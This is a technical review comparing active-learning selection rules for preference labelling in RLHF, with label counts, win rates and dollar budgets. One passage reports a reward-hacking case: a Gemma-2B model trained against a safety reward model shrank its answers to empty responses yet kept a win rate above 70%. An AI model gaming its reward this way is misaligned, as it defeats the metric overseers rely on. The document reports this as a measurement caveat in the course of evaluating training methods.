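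Cross-prompt pairs may yield less information per dollar when people label them than when a reward model simulates the labels. An annotator has to read two prompts instead of one, which costs more at an hourly wage, and may find it odd to judge whether a recipe is better than an answer about tax. A reward model always produces a label, but if it was trained only on same-prompt comparisons, its training data doesn't determine how its scores for one prompt compare with its scores for another. The simulated labels improved rankings within each prompt, so they carried useful information, but human labels on cross-prompt pairs could be much noisier.

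### Simulated and replayed labels

Four of the five studies relied on simulated labels for their main results. Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulator answered a repeated question the same way about 62% of the time, which is within the usual range of agreement between human annotators. The amount of noise is therefore realistic, but its form may not be. The simulator drew its choices from the Bradley-Terry formula, and the rules used the same formula to predict them, so a large gap in quality did produce a reliable label, as the rules assumed. Human annotators also misread questions and differ in what they value, and a rule that ignores this can greatly overstate what a label is worth.

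The performance of Zhou and Biyik's filter was sensitive to its noise setting. Their simulated annotators chose the worse clip in roughly 5% to 15% of comparisons, depending on the task. After a search, Zhou and Biyik set the noise parameter to 0.07, which they describe as allowing for mistakes at about that rate. In combination with the starting uncertainty, too low a value made the model overfit after a few labels, and too high a value kept it from learning much. A developer buying human labels would have to find the right setting without knowing the error rate.

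Dwaracherla et al. and Shen et al. also used a reward model both to supply the labels and to judge the result. If the labeling model has a consistent bias, a rule that helps the trained model learn that bias faster gets a better score. The labeling model in Dwaracherla et al. agreed with 75.5% of human choices on a helpfulness test set, so the reward models trained on its labels may have partly learned its quirks.

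Melo and colleagues avoided both problems by using human choices in both the training and test sets, so their comparison between EIG and predictive entropy is the most relevant to a developer, despite the doubt about β. But they replayed stored labels, so their rule could choose only from pairs that someone had already labelled. By the end, it had selected about a quarter of the pool and used up most of the distinct prompts, so a larger pool might have given it a bigger advantage over random selection.

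In a supplementary test, Zhou and Biyik used labels from crowd workers instead of simulated annotators. None of the five methods predicted the workers' choices well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differences in the workers' preferences. Their filter assumes a single annotator with one set of preferences, and more informative questions can't correct that assumption.

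## Evidence from trained language models

A better reward model doesn't guarantee a better language model, so some studies also train the language model and test its answers. Three from 2026 reached different results. Asghari and colleagues matched standard training with less than a tenth of the labels. Melikidze and colleagues found that labelling the most uncertain pairs worked worse than labelling random ones, while labelling pairs with a large gap in quality worked much better. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues) found no consistent benefit from selecting which examples to label.

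| Study | Language model trained | Candidate responses | Pairs the rule looks for | Prompts | Who labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Gemma, 9 billion parameters | 16 from the current model | choice probability varies most across an ensemble | 200,000 | a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Tulu 3, 8 billion | one from each of 30 other models | most uncertain (InfoMax) or largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | about 60,000 | Qwen 3 235B |
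| Oh and colleagues | four models, 1.7 to 7 billion | several from the current model | prompts with varied answers, then the largest score gaps | 10,000 per task | three reward models and the GPT-5 family |

AI models supplied all the labels, and none of the studies gives labels different prices. Their savings are therefore in labels, not dollars.

### What produced the tenfold saving

Asghari and colleagues compared four procedures:

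- Offline RLHF labels pairs of responses from the starting model, trains a reward model on them, and then trains the language model.
- Periodic RLHF repeats this after every 25,600 labels, using the improved language model to write the next responses.
- Online RLHF updates both models after every 64 labels. For each prompt, the current model writes 16 responses and two random ones go to the annotator.
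- Information-directed exploration is online RLHF with the random pair replaced by the one whose choice probability varies most across the ensemble, a close relative of expected information gain (EIG).

Each language model answered 1,000 new prompts, and its win rate was the average probability that the simulated annotator would prefer its answer to the starting model's. Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate of offline RLHF with 200,000.

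The procedures in that comparison differ in much more than the selection rule. The online procedures label fresh responses from an improving model, while offline RLHF labels responses from the starting model throughout. The online procedures also train the language model on the best and worst of its 16 responses, as scored by the reward model, whereas offline RLHF trains it on random pairs. They also add a small positive constant, called an "affirmative nudge", to every training signal. Without it, online training improved the model for a while and then ruined it.

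The comparison between the two online procedures isolates the effect of selection much better. Information-directed exploration also uses a larger network on top of the language model, but Asghari and colleagues report that this didn't help the other procedures. They describe both the gain from online training and the gain from exploration as enormous, but they give a figure only for the saving over offline RLHF. That tenfold saving comes from online training, exploration and the larger network combined, so a developer who already trains online should expect a smaller saving from adding selection.

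Their projection of a thousandfold saving is much less certain. They fitted each procedure's win rate w after n labels with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are constants, and extended the curves until information-directed exploration with 1 million labels matched offline RLHF with 1 billion. That is 5,000 times as many labels as they gave offline RLHF. The two savings they quote, about tenfold at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold at 1 million, imply that b is 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at 1 million labels would be about 230-fold. The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100%, which would require the annotator to be almost certain of its preference on every prompt.

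In Asghari and colleagues' study, as in Dwaracherla and colleagues', the same simulated annotator supplied the labels and judged the result. Oh and colleagues give an extreme example of how a language model can exploit this. They trained Gemma-2B on labels from a reward model designed for safety, and its average response shrank from 206 characters to none, with all 16 sampled responses empty by step 500. The same reward model still gave it a win rate above 70%. Asghari and colleagues' annotator was far larger than the model they trained, which makes a failure this extreme less likely, but they report no independent benchmark.

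### Informative labels, poor training pairs

Melikidze and colleagues used independent benchmarks to compare selection rules. They applied each rule to the same prompts and the same 30 responses per prompt, producing a separate dataset for each rule. They then used each dataset to train the same language model with DPO and to train a separate reward model. They tested the language models on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general answer quality, and the reward models on RewardBench 2.

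Both InfoMax and DeltaUCB use an ensemble to put upper and lower limits on each response's score. For each pair, these limits give a range of plausible probabilities that one response beats the other. InfoMax picks the pair with the widest range, and DeltaUCB picks the pair whose range reaches the highest probability. Suppose every score is uncertain by half a point either way. If responses A and B have equal predicted scores, the probability that A beats B could be anywhere from 27% to 73%. If A's predicted score is three points higher, the range is 88% to 98%. InfoMax picks the first pair because its range is wider, and DeltaUCB picks the second because 98% is higher than 73%.

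The table compares these rules with some of the others in the study. The judge scored each response from 1 to 5. The last two columns give the gain over the untrained starting point, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

| Rule | Preferred response | Rejected response | Gain, language model (DPO) | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 3.7 | 3.2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
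| Double Thompson sampling | 4.9 | 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.7 | 2.1 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| MaxMin (best and worst of 30) | 4.9 | 1.6 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen (one large and one small model) | 4.5 | 2.9 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Labels chosen by InfoMax trained a reward model about as well as labels chosen at random. The difference was 0.019, just under the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. But InfoMax's labels produced a clearly worse language model. Noisy labels probably don't explain this failure, because the judge scored responses with its randomness switched off, which left little noise for a better measure of information to subtract.

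A more likely explanation is that DPO uses each pair as an example of what to write. It makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, so the quality of both responses matters as well as the label. With InfoMax, the language model was often learning to favour a mediocre response over a slightly worse one. InfoMax's preferred responses averaged 3.7, below the 4.0 average for all responses in the random dataset.

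Suppose a prompt has a good response worth 5 points and two poor ones worth 2 and 1. The reward model already ranks the good response first with high confidence but is uncertain about the order of the other two, so a label on the two poor responses gives it the most information. If the developer then uses that pair for DPO, the language model learns to prefer the 2-point response to the 1-point one but gets no training towards the 5-point response. Comparing the best and worst responses would give the reward model almost no information, but it would train the language model to write good answers.

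Learning to rank two poor responses doesn't harm a reward model, because it never has to write responses itself. This could explain why InfoMax did so much better in the last column. Double Thompson sampling, by contrast, selects good responses, and Dwaracherla and colleagues found it the best rule for training a reward model to choose among a model's answers. But the two responses in each pair differ in quality by only 0.3 points on average, which leaves DPO little to learn from.

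Asghari and colleagues avoid the conflict by training the reward model and the language model on different but overlapping sets of pairs. The annotator labels the most uncertain pairs, which train the reward model. The language model trains on those pairs and on pairs of the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest, both for the same prompts and for a new batch. Roughly three quarters of the language model's training pairs need no label. Even on labelled pairs, its training signal comes from the reward model's predicted probability, not directly from the annotator's choice.

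Despite DeltaUCB's success, the pairs that are most useful for DPO may be among the least worth paying to label. If a reward model can already predict which response will win, the developer can train on the prediction instead. DeltaQwen comes close to doing this. It pairs responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 0.6-billion-parameter one, and treats the larger model's response as better. It requires no paid labels, yet it produced the best language model in the table.

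DeltaQwen assumes that the larger model is reliably better, which won't be true for every subject, and its pairs trained the worst reward model in the table. A developer who needs a reward model, or who works in a field where that assumption fails, still has to buy some labels. DeltaUCB selects pairs by how large the gap between the two responses could plausibly be, so it doesn't only find obvious winners, and some of its labels will correct the reward model.

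The ranking of the three main rules for DPO held on three other sets of prompts. DeltaUCB beat random selection by 0.062 to 0.064, and random selection beat InfoMax by 0.021 to 0.032. For reward models, InfoMax beat random selection on two of the three sets and did worse on the third.

DeltaUCB's advantage over random selection varied across the tests. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares the model's answers with a reference model's, DeltaUCB gained 0.281 and random selection gained 0.077. The gains were 0.137 and 0.056 on truthfulness, and 0.040 and 0.024 in mathematics. Random selection was slightly ahead on instruction following. A developer who wants to improve a model's mathematics would get much less from the rule than its average suggests.

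DeltaUCB's mean gains over five random seeds were also lower than its main results, at 0.101 instead of 0.120 for the language model and 0.282 instead of 0.339 for the reward model. The language model's mean gain is still more than twice the gain from random selection, but the reward model's is almost the same as random selection's 0.278. Melikidze and colleagues tuned the rule separately for the two tasks, which may explain part of the difference if the repeated runs used only one of the settings.

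DPO trained a better language model with 5,000 to 10,000 labels on pairs chosen by DeltaUCB or a related rule than with 60,000 labels on random pairs, which is at least five sixths fewer labels. The reduction was only about a third for reward models, which needed about 40,000 labels on actively selected pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

### Selection in online DPO

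Oh and colleagues tested selection with online DPO, in which the current language model writes the responses, an annotator compares them, and the model trains directly on the result. Online DPO has no separate reward model that could learn from an informative pair and then be used to train the language model.

One study compared random selection with active preference learning, a two-stage rule adapted from earlier work. The rule first picks the prompts for which the language model's own responses have the highest entropy. It then picks the response pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, the score that direct preference optimization (DPO) derives from how far the current model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The comparison covered 27 combinations of language model, judge and task, usually with three runs of each.

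Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 combinations, and the active rule had the higher rate in 10. Random selection won all six comparisons judged by a GPT-5 family model. For Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-5 as the judge, random selection's win rate against the starting model was 54.7% and the active rule's was 49.0%, so training on the pairs the active rule selected gave no improvement.

The active rule also took about 20 times as long as random selection. One cycle of generating responses, choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds on an Nvidia H200 processor, compared with 9 seconds. If each cycle covers a batch of 64 pairs, the extra time is less than 3 seconds per label. That matters little if a person takes minutes to judge each pair, but an AI model could easily judge a pair in less time than that.

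The active rule helped most clearly with Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task. With random selection, the model's average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another. With the active rule, it changed by less than half a point. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may make training more stable when a model is prone to collapse.

A few bad runs seem to explain these averages. Under the second judge, random selection had a mean win rate of 79%, with a standard deviation of 32 points over three runs. Those figures fit two runs at about 97% and one at about 42%. One collapse in three runs with random selection, and none in three without it, is weak evidence that the selection method made the difference.

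On general instruction following, the active rule also led to collapses. Under one judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost an average of 9.4 points with the active rule but gained 1.1 with random selection. Across all 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six with random selection and in three with the active rule. The active rule may well reduce the risk of collapse, but showing this would take many more runs.

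The result provides little evidence about EIG, because neither stage estimates it. The first stage's entropy measures uncertainty about what to write, not about which response an annotator will prefer. A request for a poem has high entropy because there are many possible poems, even if the model can predict exactly which ones annotators will prefer. The formula also adds up uncertainty over the whole response, so it tends to favour prompts with long answers.

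The second stage favours pairs whose outcome the model predicts with high confidence. If the implicit rewards differ by three points, the predictive entropy is only 0.28 bits, and the EIG can't be higher than that. At the start of training, the current model and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the second stage can't rank the pairs.

Like DeltaUCB, this stage selects for a large gap, but under much less favorable conditions. Melikidze and colleagues estimated gaps with a reward model that already had extensive training, and chose from responses by 30 models of very different quality. When they limited a method closely related to DeltaUCB to responses from the 15 largest models, its gain with DPO fell from 0.112 to 0.017. With responses from the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was 0.090. Selecting for large gaps may therefore achieve little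 when all the candidates come from one model.

**Sharpe-ratio selection.** Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, propose a rule that favours the opposite kind of pair. In finance, the Sharpe ratio divides an investment's expected return by its risk. Here the return is the size of the update a label would cause in DPO, and the risk is how much that size depends on which response the annotator prefers. They wanted to avoid pairs such as a sensible answer and gibberish, where the update would be large only if the annotator made the surprising choice.

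Let p be the model's probability that A wins. The update is proportional to 1 − p if A wins and to p if B wins. If the rule treats the two outcomes as equally likely, the average of these is 1/2 and the standard deviation is |2p − 1|/2, so

score = 1 / |2p − 1|.

A pair with p = 90% scores 1.25, a pair with p = 60% scores 5, and the score grows without limit as p approaches 50%. A second version weights the outcomes by p and 1 − p, which gives 2√(p(1 − p)) / |2p − 1|. Both versions rank pairs in the same order as predictive entropy, so the method is uncertainty sampling.

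Two very different answers can produce a much larger update than two near-copies. The factor that represents this difference is the part of the update that could have changed the rule, but it appears in both the average and the standard deviation, so the division cancels it.

Belakaria and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Pythia-2.8B on two datasets of stored human preferences. Using less than 18% of the available pairs, they report win rates up to 5% higher than a baseline method's, measured against the responses people had preferred. This is a best case, but it shows that uncertain pairs aren't always bad for DPO. Each prompt came with only two responses, so they could use the rule to choose between prompts, but not to search 30 responses for the two whose quality was hardest to predict.

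*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) is another active-learning method for DPO. Asghari and colleagues cite it and the Sharpe-ratio paper as signs that training without a separate reward model is promising. Their own attempts at this did somewhat better than offline RLHF but couldn't compete with online RLHF that used a reward model.

### Why the studies disagree

Online training explains part of why Asghari and colleagues' method outperformed offline RLHF. It doesn't explain why selection helped in their study but not in Oh and colleagues', because both studies compared a selection rule with randomly chosen pairs during online training.

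Oh and colleagues argue that modern language models need so little steering that almost any comparison of their own responses is enough. That can't be the whole explanation, because selected and random pairs would then give similar results. When GPT-5-mini judged Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, random selection reached a win rate of 85% and the active rule only 66%, so the choice of pairs mattered and the rule chose worse ones. Asghari and colleagues also trained a larger model than any in Oh and colleagues' study and still report a benefit from selection.

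**The training algorithm.** Melikidze and colleagues tested this by training on the same datasets with two alternatives to DPO, called IPO and SimPO.

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | 0.016 | −0.264 | 0.013 |
| Random | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |

With the alternatives to DPO, random selection nearly matched DeltaUCB. Switching from DPO to SimPO while still selecting pairs at random raised the gain by 0.120, whereas keeping DPO and switching from random selection to DeltaUCB raised it by 0.074. The switch to SimPO required no new labels, though most of the improvement was on AlpacaEval 2. Random selection needed a large dataset to catch up, so DeltaUCB could still save labels on a small budget.

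InfoMax did badly with all three algorithms. With IPO, the language model's score in mathematics fell from 76% to almost zero. The training algorithm therefore explains much of DeltaUCB's lead over random selection but not InfoMax's failure. But all three algorithms train the language model directly on the chosen pairs, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if InfoMax's labels were used to train a reward model that then trained the language model.

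**Information about the wrong quantity.** InfoMax favoured answers from small, older models, which gave it information about parameters. Asghari and colleagues' rule chose among the current model's own responses, so it reduced uncertainty about answers the model might give, and that information improves a decision.

A reward model that scores higher on a benchmark can still provide worse labels for training. In early experiments, Melikidze and colleagues replaced their judge, which scored 0.744 on RewardBench 2, with a Skywork reward model that scored 0.839. The language models trained on the Skywork model's labels were significantly worse than those trained on the judge's.

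I find this explanation most convincing when combined with how each study used its labels. Asghari and colleagues collected labels on relevant responses and used a reward model to turn those labels into better training pairs. Melikidze and colleagues' InfoMax collected labels on less relevant responses and trained the language model on them directly. Because the studies differ in both respects, their results can't show how much each difference contributed. A developer could separate the two effects by running InfoMax on the current model's own responses, then training one copy of the language model directly on the labelled pairs and another through a reward model.

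## Evidence measured in money

Halving the number of labels halves the bill only if the selected examples cost the same to label as the others, and they often cost more. Uncertainty scores tend to be higher for longer texts (Zhang, Strubell and Hovy, 2022, *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing*), which take longer to read. Complexity and the choice of annotator also affect labeling time (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models*). Hachey, Alex and Becker (2005) found that people had more trouble with examples chosen by active learning than with random ones. If a rule needs half as many labels but each takes 60% longer, a developer who pays by the hour saves only 20%.

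By 2008, researchers in text annotation were plotting accuracy against annotators' time. They divided a score they called utility or benefit by cost, and that score usually measured uncertainty. Their results are therefore evidence about dividing by cost, not about expected information gain (EIG).

### Experiments with annotation times

Choosing which examples to annotate, known as active learning, can still save effort when effort is measured in hours instead of labels. Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, used a model of annotation time to compare ways of choosing text for part-of-speech tagging (marking each word as a noun, verb and so on). Active learning reached 96.5% accuracy with 77% fewer hours than random selection.

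Early results from dividing by cost were less promising. *Active Learning with Real Annotation Costs* (Settles, Craven and Friedland, 2008) tested it on several tasks, including extracting information from text and recognising speculative statements. It helped on an ordinary classification task, but on tasks where annotators had to label whole sequences of words, it did no better than ignoring cost and often did worse. Cost was also hard to predict. *An Analytic and Empirical Evaluation of Return-on-Investment-Based Active Learning* (Haertel, Ringger and colleagues, 2015) reports that models built to predict it explained roughly 30% to 40% of the variation in annotation time.

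**Three ways to include cost.** Tomanek and Hahn (2010), in *A Comparison of Models for Cost-Sensitive Active Learning*, worked with newspaper sentences in which annotators had marked the names of people, organisations and places. The data recorded how long each decision took, so the experiment could replay the labels and charge for them in seconds. They compared

- a cap, which excludes every sentence that takes longer than a set time;
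- a combined ranking, which takes a weighted average of a sentence's rank for uncertainty and its rank for cheapness;
- a ratio, which divides uncertainty by time.

The cap limited what the model could learn. F1 peaked at 0.84 with a cap of 7.5 seconds, which kept three quarters of the sentences, and at 0.88 with a cap of 15 seconds. The combined ranking did no better than random selection when cost and uncertainty had equal weight, but it did well when uncertainty had three quarters of the weight.

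The ratio did worse than random selection until Tomanek and Hahn rescaled the uncertainty score. The original score was u = 1 − P, where P is the model's probability for its best guess at the whole sentence. Suppose P is 20% for one sentence and 5% for another that takes three times as long to annotate. The scores are 0.80 and 0.95, so dividing by time strongly favours the first sentence. But a score can rank sentences correctly without showing how much more one is worth than another. Tomanek and Hahn replaced u with e^(20u), which makes the second sentence's score about 20 times the first's, enough to justify the longer time. They chose the 20 in the exponent by matching a different uncertainty score, not by measuring how much each sentence improved the model.

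| Method | Annotation time to reach an F1 of 0.85 | Cost at $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | over 6,060 seconds | over $25 |
| Rescaled ratio | 3,410 seconds | $14 |
| Rescaled ratio, people label only the uncertain words | 2,806 seconds | $12 |

The time savings over random selection are 44% and 54%. In an earlier experiment that counted words instead of time, Tomanek and Hahn found that labelling only the uncertain words saved over 80%. The datasets may differ, but one would expect a smaller saving in time, because an annotator who labels one word still has to read the words around it.

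The ratio also had an advantage in these results because the selection rule was given each sentence's labelling time in advance. Even so, accounting for labelling time beat ignoring it only for the first 2,500 to 4,000 seconds, depending on the uncertainty score. Tomanek and Hahn attribute this to the small pool, which had about 2,800 sentences and soon ran out of ones that were both quick to label and informative.

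**When cost takes over.** Haertel and colleagues' 2015 paper explains why the earlier results conflicted. They simulated 20 annotators correcting a model's part-of-speech tags for 50 hours each. The average time for a sentence, in seconds, came from a formula based on a study of real annotators:

time = 50.5 + 2.6 × words + 4.4 × corrections.

They then added random variation and compared seven estimates of a sentence's benefit, each divided by cost. One estimate treated every sentence as equally beneficial.

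When the rule used the true times, all seven estimates beat random selection, even the constant one. With predicted times, the constant estimate did much worse than random selection. Two others, the score that Tomanek and Hahn had to rescale and the approximation that Settles and colleagues had used for sequences, only matched random selection.

Both of these scores are nearly the same for most sentences, so dividing them by time mostly ranks sentences by how quickly they can be annotated. The formula gives about 64 seconds for a five-word sentence with no mistakes and about 112 seconds for a 20-word sentence with two mistakes. If their scores are similar, the rule selects the short sentence, even though it takes 13 seconds per word and the long one takes less than 6. Short sentences were also disproportionately uninformative.

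Predictive entropy has the same weakness on preference pairs. Every pair with a predicted probability between 32% and 68% has an entropy between 0.9 and 1 bit, so ranking such pairs by entropy per dollar is nearly the same as choosing the cheapest. EIG varies much more, from 0.004 to 0.47 bits across the four invented pairs in the section on estimation, so an informative pair can outrank a cheaper one. This helps only if the estimates are accurate, since noisy estimates also vary a lot.

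The simulation also penalized slow selection. Annotators never waited for the next sentence, so when scoring was slow, they worked from older scores. A score from a single model outperformed disagreement among a committee of five, which Haertel and colleagues attribute to the computation needed to run several models. Disagreement is the closest of their estimates to EIG. Today's much faster computers could reduce its disadvantage, but reward models are also much larger.

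### Selected human labels against cheap AI labels

These experiments assumed that a person would supply every label. Hakimi and colleagues compared the cost of selecting human labels with that of buying AI labels in bulk. GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments that remained after a filter removed those unrelated to immigration, and crowd workers labelled 5,000. Both answered the same two questions: whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile if the answer to both questions was yes.

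The labels were used to train classifiers built on four small language models, with ten runs each. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hostile and other comments. These scores are measured against the majority view of crowd workers on separate comments. The selected labels are those chosen by predictive entropy.

| Training labels | Number | Cost | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
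|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, random | 530 | $44 | 0.695 | 0.677 | 0.690 | 0.702 |
| Human, selected | 530 | $44 | 0.714 | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.704 |
| Human, all | 3,800 | $316 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| GPT-5.2, random | 530 | $0.57 | 0.713 | 0.699 | 0.701 | 0.703 |
| GPT-5.2, selected | 530 | $0.57 | 0.713 | 0.714 | 0.720 | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.2, same comments as the 3,800 human labels | 3,800 | $4.10 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
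| GPT-5.2, all | 24,774 | $28 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |

Nearly 25,000 AI labels cost less than 530 selected human labels and produced a better classifier on three of the four models, by 0.048 to 0.068. On the same three models, the AI labels also beat all 3,800 human labels, which cost about eleven times as much as the AI labels.

Price explains more of this than volume does. With 3,800 labels from each source, the average score was 0.739 for GPT-5.2 and 0.732 for people. The AI labels were therefore about as useful per label, and they cost $4 instead of $316. Buying another 21,000 AI labels raised the average only to 0.750 and lowered german-bert's score. A buyer maximising either labels per dollar or information per dollar would choose the AI labels, so the study doesn't favour either rule.

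The result also depends on which AI model provides the labels. Classifiers trained on 3,800 labels from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, were slightly worse than those trained on human labels. With the full pool, they were about equally good.

**The value of selection.** None of the four selection rules reliably beat random selection on this filtered pool, but entropy came closest. With human labels, it finished 0.016 ahead on average. If scores under random selection rise steadily with the logarithm of the number of labels, random selection would need about 620 more labels, costing $52, to match it. That is a saving of about half, though the gap is small enough that much of it could be chance. With GPT-5.2 labels, entropy's average lead was only 0.002. Even if it had also saved 620 labels there, they would have cost about 60 cents.

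One of the four rules was BALD, which scores candidates by expected information gain about the model's parameters. Entropy scored highest over the whole learning curve in 11 of the 12 combinations of language model and label source, so BALD led in at most one. Hakimi and colleagues cite the method that estimates BALD by dropout, but other research suggests that dropout measures uncertainty poorly.

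Changing the question raised classifier scores more than choosing which comments to label. Classifiers trained on 3,800 labels scored 0.018 to 0.050 lower when GPT-5.2 was asked for a single overall judgement instead of the two answers. A developer only has to change the question once, and the improvement applies to every label.

The reported tenfold saving covers only training labels. If we count every judgement a comment received, at about 5 cents each, the 3,800 training labels cost roughly $194 and the 530 cost $27. The test set cost about $222, and a developer who trains on AI labels still needs it. The AI project would then cost about $256, including $6 for the filter, compared with $422 for the human one. Including the test set therefore reduces the saving from nine tenths to two fifths.

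The test measured agreement with ordinary crowd workers on a task that needs little expertise, since most German speakers can judge whether a comment is hostile to immigrants. An independent expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88% of a sample, so the crowd was a fair substitute for an expert on this task. But comparing two medical answers may require knowledge that neither a crowd worker nor an AI model has. If the model picks the better answer only half the time, its labels provide no information, however little they cost.

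On one topic in the study, border control, the AI annotators applied the hostile label to comments more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points depending on the model and prompt. Buying more AI labels would only teach a classifier the same mistake. The topic had too few comments to affect the overall scores, but in a specialist field such mistakes could affect much of the data.

These errors could also be hard to find. Classifiers trained on human labels were more than 90% confident in 2% to 14% of their errors, compared with 11% to 30% for classifiers trained on GPT-5.2 labels. A developer who sends only uncertain cases to an expert would therefore miss a larger share of the errors with GPT-5.2 labels, so some of the expert's budget has to go to cases where the classifier is confident.

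### Budgeting for curation

Enough AI labels can become the largest item in a budget. Liu and colleagues had about 40 million preference pairs for the Skywork project and judged that relabelling them all would be too expensive, even with AI annotators. They put the human effort into the first million or so, where one human judgement could serve as an example for many cheaper AI ones.

The project used no human labels for the remaining pairs. If the reward model agreed confidently enough with a pair's existing label, the pair went into the training data without a new judgement. This is uncertainty sampling applied to AI labels, and it makes sense because scoring a pair with a small reward model costs much less than having a large language model judge it.

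At the pace and prices given in the first section, people would have produced about 80,000 to 120,000 labels, at a cost of between $8,000 and $82,000. At a tenth of a cent per judgement, having an AI judge each of the other 39 million pairs once would cost $39,000. Asking ten times per pair to get a more reliable answer would cost $390,000. Skipping half the pairs would then save $195,000, more than the total cost of the human labels.

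Good curation can also make later selection cheaper. Skywork's reward model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2 across seven benchmarks, while an earlier open model with 70 billion parameters averaged 73.8. Scoring each candidate with the smaller model takes perhaps a fortieth of the computing.

### What a twofold saving is worth

None of these experiments divides EIG by a real price for preference pairs that paid annotators judge. We can still calculate what a saving measured in labels would be worth in dollars. Suppose random selection needs N labels at a price of c each, and a selection rule needs N/k. Each selected label costs m times as much as a random one, because it takes longer, and adds s for generating and scoring candidates. Setting up and running the selection costs a fixed amount F. Selection is cheaper if

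(N/k) × (m × c + s) + F < N × c.

Suppose a rule halves the number of labels from 10,000 to 5,000, so k = 2. Scoring adds 10 cents per selected label, as in the first section's example of 100 candidates at a tenth of a cent each, and an engineer spends a week on the project at a cost of $4,000.

| | $0.50 label | $50 label |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random labels | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| 5,000 selected labels | $2,500 | $250,000 |
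| Scoring candidates | $500 | $500 |
| Engineer | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Total with selection | $7,000 | $254,500 |
| Total if selected labels take 50% longer | $8,250 | $379,500 |

Using the rule to halve the number of labels raises the total cost by 40% when each label costs 50 cents and lowers it by 49% when each costs $50. Most of the cost that selection adds is the engineer's time, which a larger project would spread over more labels. Selection breaks even on a project that would need 20,000 randomly selected labels at 50 cents each, or about 160 at $50 each. If the developer already has the software and pays nothing for the engineer, selection lowers the cost of the 50-cent project by 40%, to $3,000.

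With a twofold saving and no extra annotation time, selection loses money if s is more than the price of a label. Generating many long responses could cost 50 cents per label but is unlikely to cost $50. At $4 an hour, the 20-fold overhead that Oh and colleagues measured comes to about a third of a cent per label, which is too much for AI labels that cost a tenth of a cent.

Slower annotation reduces the saving whatever the price per label. If selected labels take 50% longer, the saving on $50 labels falls from 49% to 24%, and if they take twice as long, it disappears. Smaller savings in labels disappear with less of a slowdown. Melo and colleagues' 33% saving on Reddit posts would vanish if the selected comparisons took 50% longer. Their experiment didn't measure annotation time, so it doesn't show whether this would happen.

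Dividing EIG by predicted cost can limit the extra annotation time. Suppose ranking by EIG alone requires 5,000 labels that take 50% longer than average, while ranking by EIG per dollar requires 5,500 labels that take an average amount of time. If a label of average length costs $50, the second rule saves $100,000, because the labels cost $275,000 instead of $375,000. At 50 cents, it saves $1,000. Either saving depends on predicting which pairs will be slow to label, and a model that explains only a third of the variation in annotation time would achieve only part of it.
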